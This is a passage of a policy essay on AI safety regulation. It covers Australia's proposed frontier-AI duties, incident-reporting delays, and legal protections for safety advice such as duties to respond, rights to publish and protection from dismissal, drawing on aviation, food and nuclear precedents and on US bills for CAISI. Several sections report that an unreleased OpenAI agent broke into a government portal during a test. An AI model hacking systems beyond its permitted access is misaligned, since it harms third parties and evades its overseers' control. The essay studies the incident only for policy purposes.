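| Proposed | Duties on frontier AI companies to manage serious risks, secure their models, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly; a regulator able to impose significant penalties |
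| Already law, from 10 December | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when computers make, or substantially help make, significant decisions about people |

The privacy rule described in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) is unrelated to the break-in. Ministers have promised details of the new standards by the end of the year and a bill in 2027, according to Information Age. At the start of December, they had not set a reporting deadline or a start date.

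The criminal law recommendation is even less settled. Officials are to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wanted to rule out the defence that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not investigated, so no court has considered whether OpenAI broke existing law. Reports that it did not are therefore unconfirmed.

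On 12 October, a parliamentary committee set up in August wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting.

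David Pocock, an independent senator, then accused the prime minister's office of vetting the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and marked some passages "fine". The committee's two chairs, one from the government and one from the opposition, insisted that the committee worked independently. The notes do not show that the adviser removed any safety advice. But ministers later said their November proposals were in line with the letter, and that agreement means less if the prime minister's office helped edit it.

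The committee later made 46 recommendations in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI laboratories. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to duplicate those institutes' tests, but it would depend on them. The committee also recommends more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute.

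Another recommendation would stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it is required to report about a possible break-in. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on the evidence they found. Without this protection, a company that discovered an old break-in would have a reason not to write it down.

Ministers were meanwhile willing to annoy the technology industry and the American government over a different law. In late November they agreed to raise the maximum fine in a bill on online harm to 5% of a company's global revenue, in return for the Greens' votes. The American ambassador complained about "disproportionate compliance burdens" on American companies, according to WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*. The bill covers chatbots, but it is meant to protect users from harmful material and conduct online, so it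 would do little about an AI agent hacking a server during a test.

### Whether the guardrails would have helped

The 2024 guardrails probably would not have prevented the break-in. They were aimed mainly at AI that companies sell and organisations use. OpenAI's agent was an unreleased internal system, and a law based on the guardrails might not have covered such a system in a foreign company's laboratory. The portal was also an old system with a weakness that a human hacker could have exploited. The Department of Home Affairs has since ordered a check of systems across the government by March 2027.

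The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. If Australia had passed an act by mid-2025 with the same delay, its duties would have begun only just before the break-in.

It is also unclear whether the guardrails would have sped up reporting. None of the ten set a deadline for telling the government about an incident, and the duty to share information was about sharing it with other companies in the supply chain.

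Even a strict reporting rule would have removed less than half of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify a staffed office within three days of discovery, and that office had told ministers within a day, the government would have known after about 58 days instead of 92. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the break-in, so better monitoring could have saved more time than a reporting deadline. The guardrail on testing and monitoring might have helped if it had applied to internal models. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets its staff stop training if a model misuses the internet.

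This supports the Productivity Commission's case for waiting. Rules written in 2024 would have focused mostly on other dangers, and ministers now know that the rules need to cover agents inside the laboratory. The November proposals could even pass the commission's own test, because a hacking law written for people may not apply when nobody intended the hacking.

However, Australia learned this from an accident that happened to do little damage, not from the planned reviews of its laws, and it had already abandoned the expert body that might have warned it. Ten months before the break-in, the specialists in Sadler's exercise had pointed out that nobody was responsible for general-purpose models. They had ranked access to dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks, as the top priority to address. A narrow law on reporting and outside testing would have been easy to correct later,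 so the argument for waiting was much weaker for those two duties than for all ten guardrails.

### What the break-in changed

Ministers had started to return to regulation before they knew about the break-in. In July 2026 Albanese announced national AI standards and an Office of AI in his own department, and said he expected to legislate early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*). The law firm Lander & Rogers noted that month that the government was considering AI regulation again, in a more targeted form than the guardrails.

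But the July announcement was mostly about data centres, including a requirement that they pay for their own power supply. It mentioned safety only briefly and included no regulator for frontier models. A September consultation paper also proposed incident reporting for frontier AI training, along with rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported on the consultation in early October, so it is hard to tell whether officials added the reporting rule before or after they heard from OpenAI.

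The November proposals were much broader. They would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia, including those that train their models elsewhere, and they added the regulator and its penalties. The planned date for legislation did not get any earlier. In July it was early 2027, and in November it was 2027. The break-in seems to have changed the content of the standards more than their timing. As after the ValuJet crash, officials quickly promised a rule once an accident had made it hard to defend not having one, but Australia's rule has yet to reach Parliament.

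The government also had other reasons to adopt binding rules. It wants companies to build data centres and train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this will give it more influence over them. But many Australians dislike the data centres' demand for power and distrust the companies. At the November announcement Albanese called public acceptance, or "social licence", "absolutely critical", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The hope of economic gains from AI had been an argument against binding rules in 2025, but a year later ministers thought they needed such rules to win public support for the investment.

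## Laws that protect safety advice

Australia's government could publish the recommendations of its Medicare review and withhold the findings because the Australian AI Safety Institute has no legal right to publish its own advice. Some older safety bodies have that right. Legislators have also required ministers to respond to advice, moved safety bodies out of ministries that promote an industry, and restricted when those bodies' leaders can be dismissed. Governments have found ways around all four protections.

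### Duties to respond

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the US transport secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will start work on adopting all of it, part of it, or none of it. The secretary must also give a timetable for any part the department accepts and detailed reasons for any part it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the answer in a free public database. For airline safety, the secretary must also send Congress a yearly report that lists unfinished and refused recommendations and explains any missed deadlines.

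The FAA's answers on cargo-hold fires show how much the duty can achieve and how an agency can avoid it. A 1975 law set the three permitted answers, so they already applied when the NTSB asked for detectors and extinguishers. The FAA first replied that it was considering a rule, which did not clearly fit any of the three, and took more than four years to refuse. The NTSB had no cost estimate or argument to dispute until the FAA refused.

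The law sets no penalty for a late or vague answer. In 2002 Congress passed a separate law telling pipeline safety officials to "fully comply" with the duty to respond, which suggests they hadn't been. The duty also applies only to the transport secretary. The NTSB asks everyone else to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but its advice to recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* begins with "Please respond." If a recipient doesn't reply, the recommendation stays classified as "Open—Await Response".

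Canadian ministers have 90 days to answer the Transportation Safety Board. They must describe what they have done or will do, or give written reasons for doing nothing or something different. In July 2013 a runaway oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The board recommended tougher tank cars on 23 January 2014, and the transport minister, Lisa Raitt, answered on 23 April, the ninetieth day. She ordered companies to stop carrying dangerous goods in the 5,000 weakest cars within 30 days and gave them three years to replace or strengthen others of the same type. The deadline probably affected the date of her answer more than its content, since inaction was already hard to defend after 47 deaths. A minister can also meet the deadline by promising action that then takes years to complete.

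Regulations under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 set the 56-day deadline for answering coroners in England and Wales. The answer must either give a timetable for action or explain why no action will be taken. An earlier rule set the same limit when Eric Pickles answered the Lakanal House coroner in 2013, but nothing obliged his department to tell the coroner when his timetable slipped.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the housing department kept no record of the recommendations it received or of what it did about them. The Law Gazette reported that the inquiry wanted a legal duty on the government to keep a public record of recommendations by select committees, coroners and public inquiries. The record would describe the steps taken on each recommendation and give reasons for any refusal.

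The UK Government accepted this recommendation only in principle. It promised to keep a record of recommendations made by public inquiries since 2024, and to "consider" making the record a legal requirement. That record would have left out the inquiry's main examples of neglected advice, a select committee's report of 1999 and a coroner's letter of 2013. The government noted that coroners' and select committees' reports were already public, but these are a poor substitute because they cannot show what a department did afterwards. In 2026 the government was voluntarily publishing that information for the Grenfell recommendations in quarterly progress reports.

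### The right to publish

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s, mainly through feed containing the remains of other cattle. Government vets identified it in late 1986. They worked for the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which looked after the interests of farmers and food companies and shared responsibility for food safety with the Department of Health. In early 1987 the ministry restricted what its scientists could tell outsiders about the disease. For years afterwards ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human brain disease, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

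The official BSE inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that officials had sincerely thought the danger to people was remote, and had reassured the public too much because they were so anxious to prevent a panic. It did not find that the government had lied, or that the ministry had put farmers before consumers as a matter of policy. These findings weaken the usual account of BSE as a simple case of a ministry protecting its industry. The episode still supports letting scientists publish, because consumers heard about the risk mainly from a ministry that also had an interest in beef sales, and could not tell whether its reassurance was honest.

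The Food Standards Act 1999 created the Food Standards Agency, which answers to a board instead of a minister. Section 19 allows the agency to publish its advice to ministers, and other information it holds, however it sees fit and without ministers' consent. It must first consider whether any need for confidentiality outweighs the public interest, and it cannot publish what another law prohibits.

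One of the agency's most important uses of this freedom concerned BSE itself. Since 1996 a rule had kept almost all cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply. In July 2003 the agency publicly advised ministers to replace the ban with testing, because the epidemic had shrunk and the ban's cost was now out of proportion to the remaining risk. Ministers waited until December 2004 to announce the change, and the ban ended in November 2005. Because the agency was arguing for a lighter rule, the case shows that a right to publish does not always help those who want more regulation.

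In 2008 the agency used the same freedom to ask for a restriction. Research it had funded at the University of Southampton linked mixtures of artificial colours and a preservative to hyperactive behaviour in children. The agency's board recommended that manufacturers voluntarily stop using six colours by the end of 2009. It also recommended that the European Union phase them out, but the EU chose warning labels instead.

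Ministers cannot easily stop the agency from publishing, but they can change the subjects it covers. In 2010 the coalition government moved nutrition policy in England to the Department of Health. The agency had spent years promoting traffic-light labels for fat, sugar and salt, which many food companies opposed. The government presented the move as a tidier division of work, and there is no clear evidence of retaliation. But the agency could no longer use its right to publish on one of its most contentious subjects. Britain's technology secretary removed bias from AISI's remit even more easily in 2025, because no statute defined that remit.

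### Separation from the promoting ministry

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage and regulate nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers updating the study in the mid-1960s put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths, and the commission did not publish their work. The papers became public in 1973.

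Congress abolished the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a new energy research agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over development. The NRC could be tough. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down after engineers found an error in the calculations of whether the reactors' pipes could withstand an earthquake.

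Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident saw signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new agency.

Separation also left the regulator with less expertise. The national laboratories, which knew most about how reactors fail, went to the agency responsible for development, so the NRC had to buy much of its safety research from them. A separate body can also lose influence, because it may hear of a policy only after the ministry that promotes the industry has drafted it. Similarly, an AI testing institute outside government would be freer to criticise, but it might lose access to intelligence about attacks and to the ministers who decide what to do.

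A government can restore a safety regulator's duty to promote its industry without merging it again with the body that does the promoting. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to say in its mission statement that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause.

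### Protection from dismissal

The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Many American commissions have a similar clause. The Supreme Court upheld one in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, after President Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

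In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the same commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". The statute does not list that as a ground for dismissal. Both sued, though Bedoya later withdrew. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision.

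The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them. It said this power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name. The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that early American politicians disagreed about it. They also objected that the majority had exempted the Federal Reserve without a convincing reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

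These very likely include the NRC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, both of which write binding safety rules. Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of the product safety body, as Texas Standard noted. The NTSB's position is less certain, because it cannot make safety rules but does hear appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, so a body that only investigates, tests and publishes may still have an argument for protecting its leaders. That argument is weak, because the majority also declared anything left of the 1935 decision "overruled".

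The protection was weak even before the ruling. A trial court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. A safety official in the same position could miss important decisions while the case was pending, even if they eventually won.

Congress could also require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it can act, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would give the Senate leverage when it refuses to confirm the president's nominees. The NTSB already has such a rule. For a safety body it could easily backfire, because a president who wants less advice can leave seats empty, and the Chemical Safety Board was down to two members in January 2026. Procedural rules look more promising. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies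 do their work, so a US legal duty to publish safety advice or respond to it is probably safer from legal challenge now than a director's job security.

British ministers can remove a regulator's leader without formally dismissing them. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, stepped down before the end of his term because ministers wanted more emphasis on growth. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, became interim chair. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. Because he agreed to go, ministers did not have to show that they had legal grounds to dismiss him. The authority regulates competition, not safety, but the growth duty also applies to safety regulators, and their leaders have probably noticed his departure.

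### What the AI institutes have in law

AISI, CAISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute have none of these four protections. No minister or company has a legal duty to answer them, and all three are in departments that also promote AI. AISI published its November letter because the prime minister wanted it published, and no law prevented officials from halting CAISI's reports.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. NIST lists CAISI's tasks on a web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the commerce secretary can change them at will.

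Several bills of 2026 would write testing into law. Four senators from both parties introduced one in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. They then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to a single committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how their FRONTIER Act, which covers safety rules for the largest developers, would work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a rival bill from November.

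| Bill | Who would examine models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | CAISI, made permanent | None described |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | CAISI, made permanent within NIST and renamed | None |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Private auditors, licensed by a new Commerce Department office | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| American AI Security Act (House) | National Security Agency | Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations |

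The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. The House science committee approved it on 25 June (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026) in a unanimous vote (Roll Call, 2026). It would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a spending ceiling.

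The 16 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let CAISI's director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". A director with that power could have pointed to it when officials told CAISI to stop publishing. But the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the bill does not protect the director from dismissal. Officials who wanted to stop a report could therefore replace the director with someone more cooperative. The White House removed a CAISI director in April after four days.

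The bill would also prohibit CAISI from publishing any information a developer supplied, unless the developer agreed. It isn't clear whether this covers the results of CAISI's own tests on a model a company lent it. If it does, the right to publish would apply mainly to models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, and American companies could veto reports about their unreleased models.

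Another clause would stop any government body from using such information to regulate the developer's related activities, which would give companies less reason to fear voluntary testing. American law similarly keeps NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but the FAA can still base rules on them. Under the AI bill, a regulator might have to ignore the best evidence of a danger because it came from CAISI.

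CAISI would gain more influence inside government. The president's staff would have to include its director in any interagency discussions they convene on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, though nobody would have to answer them. The arrangement would expire after five years. The commerce secretary could choose to study moving CAISI out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department.

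Obernolte argues for the bill on the grounds of continuity. He told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards. Congress could therefore make CAISI permanent and still have it give less advice about dangers.

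The FRONTIER Act, which does not mention CAISI, would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write rules, receive incident reports and license the private auditors. An auditor who thought that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding. According to Trahan's summary, the secretary would have to send Congress every emergency order, but the summary describes no duty to explain a decision not to issue one after a warning.

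The bill would also do little to set up the new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill establishes the office in a single line among the definitions and gives it no funding or hiring powers, although the office would have only 180 days to write its main rules. Trahan outlined changes on 19 November, but no new text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

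The American AI Security Act would give safety advice the most force. Developers would have to show the NSA their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, it would lose its chance to object and the developer could release the model. Under the NTSB's law, the government faces no consequence for a late reply.

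None of the bills the science committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Objections to protecting advice

Many people object to laws that strengthen unelected advisers, because voters cannot remove them as they can a minister. The objection is strongest against the NSA bill, which would make advice almost an order. It is much weaker against a duty to respond, since a minister can reject the advice and only has to explain why. Publication does put pressure on ministers, however, and a body that never has to weigh costs can use that pressure irresponsibly. The Food Standards Agency's statute partly addresses this by requiring the agency to take costs and benefits into account.

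A second worry is that people write more guardedly when they expect publication. Officials might share their real doubts in conversation instead of in a report, and a body that dislikes controversy might recommend less. This is plausible, but private advice is not always candid either. Britain's housing officials advised ministers in private before the Grenfell Tower fire, but did not tell them that the new timetable broke the promise to the coroner. An expert named on a published warning at least has a reason to make sure it is right.

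The need to keep some test results secret is a stronger objection to publishing safety advice. The Food Standards Agency has a duty to weigh confidentiality before it publishes, and an AI institute could have a similar one. The institute could publish its conclusion, such as that a model can break into a certain kind of system, without revealing the method. It could give the full report to legislators with security clearance, who could then check whether ministers had a good reason for refusing the advice. Some findings would still be too sensitive to publish even in outline, but the institute would decide which ones, rather than a minister who might find the report embarrassing.
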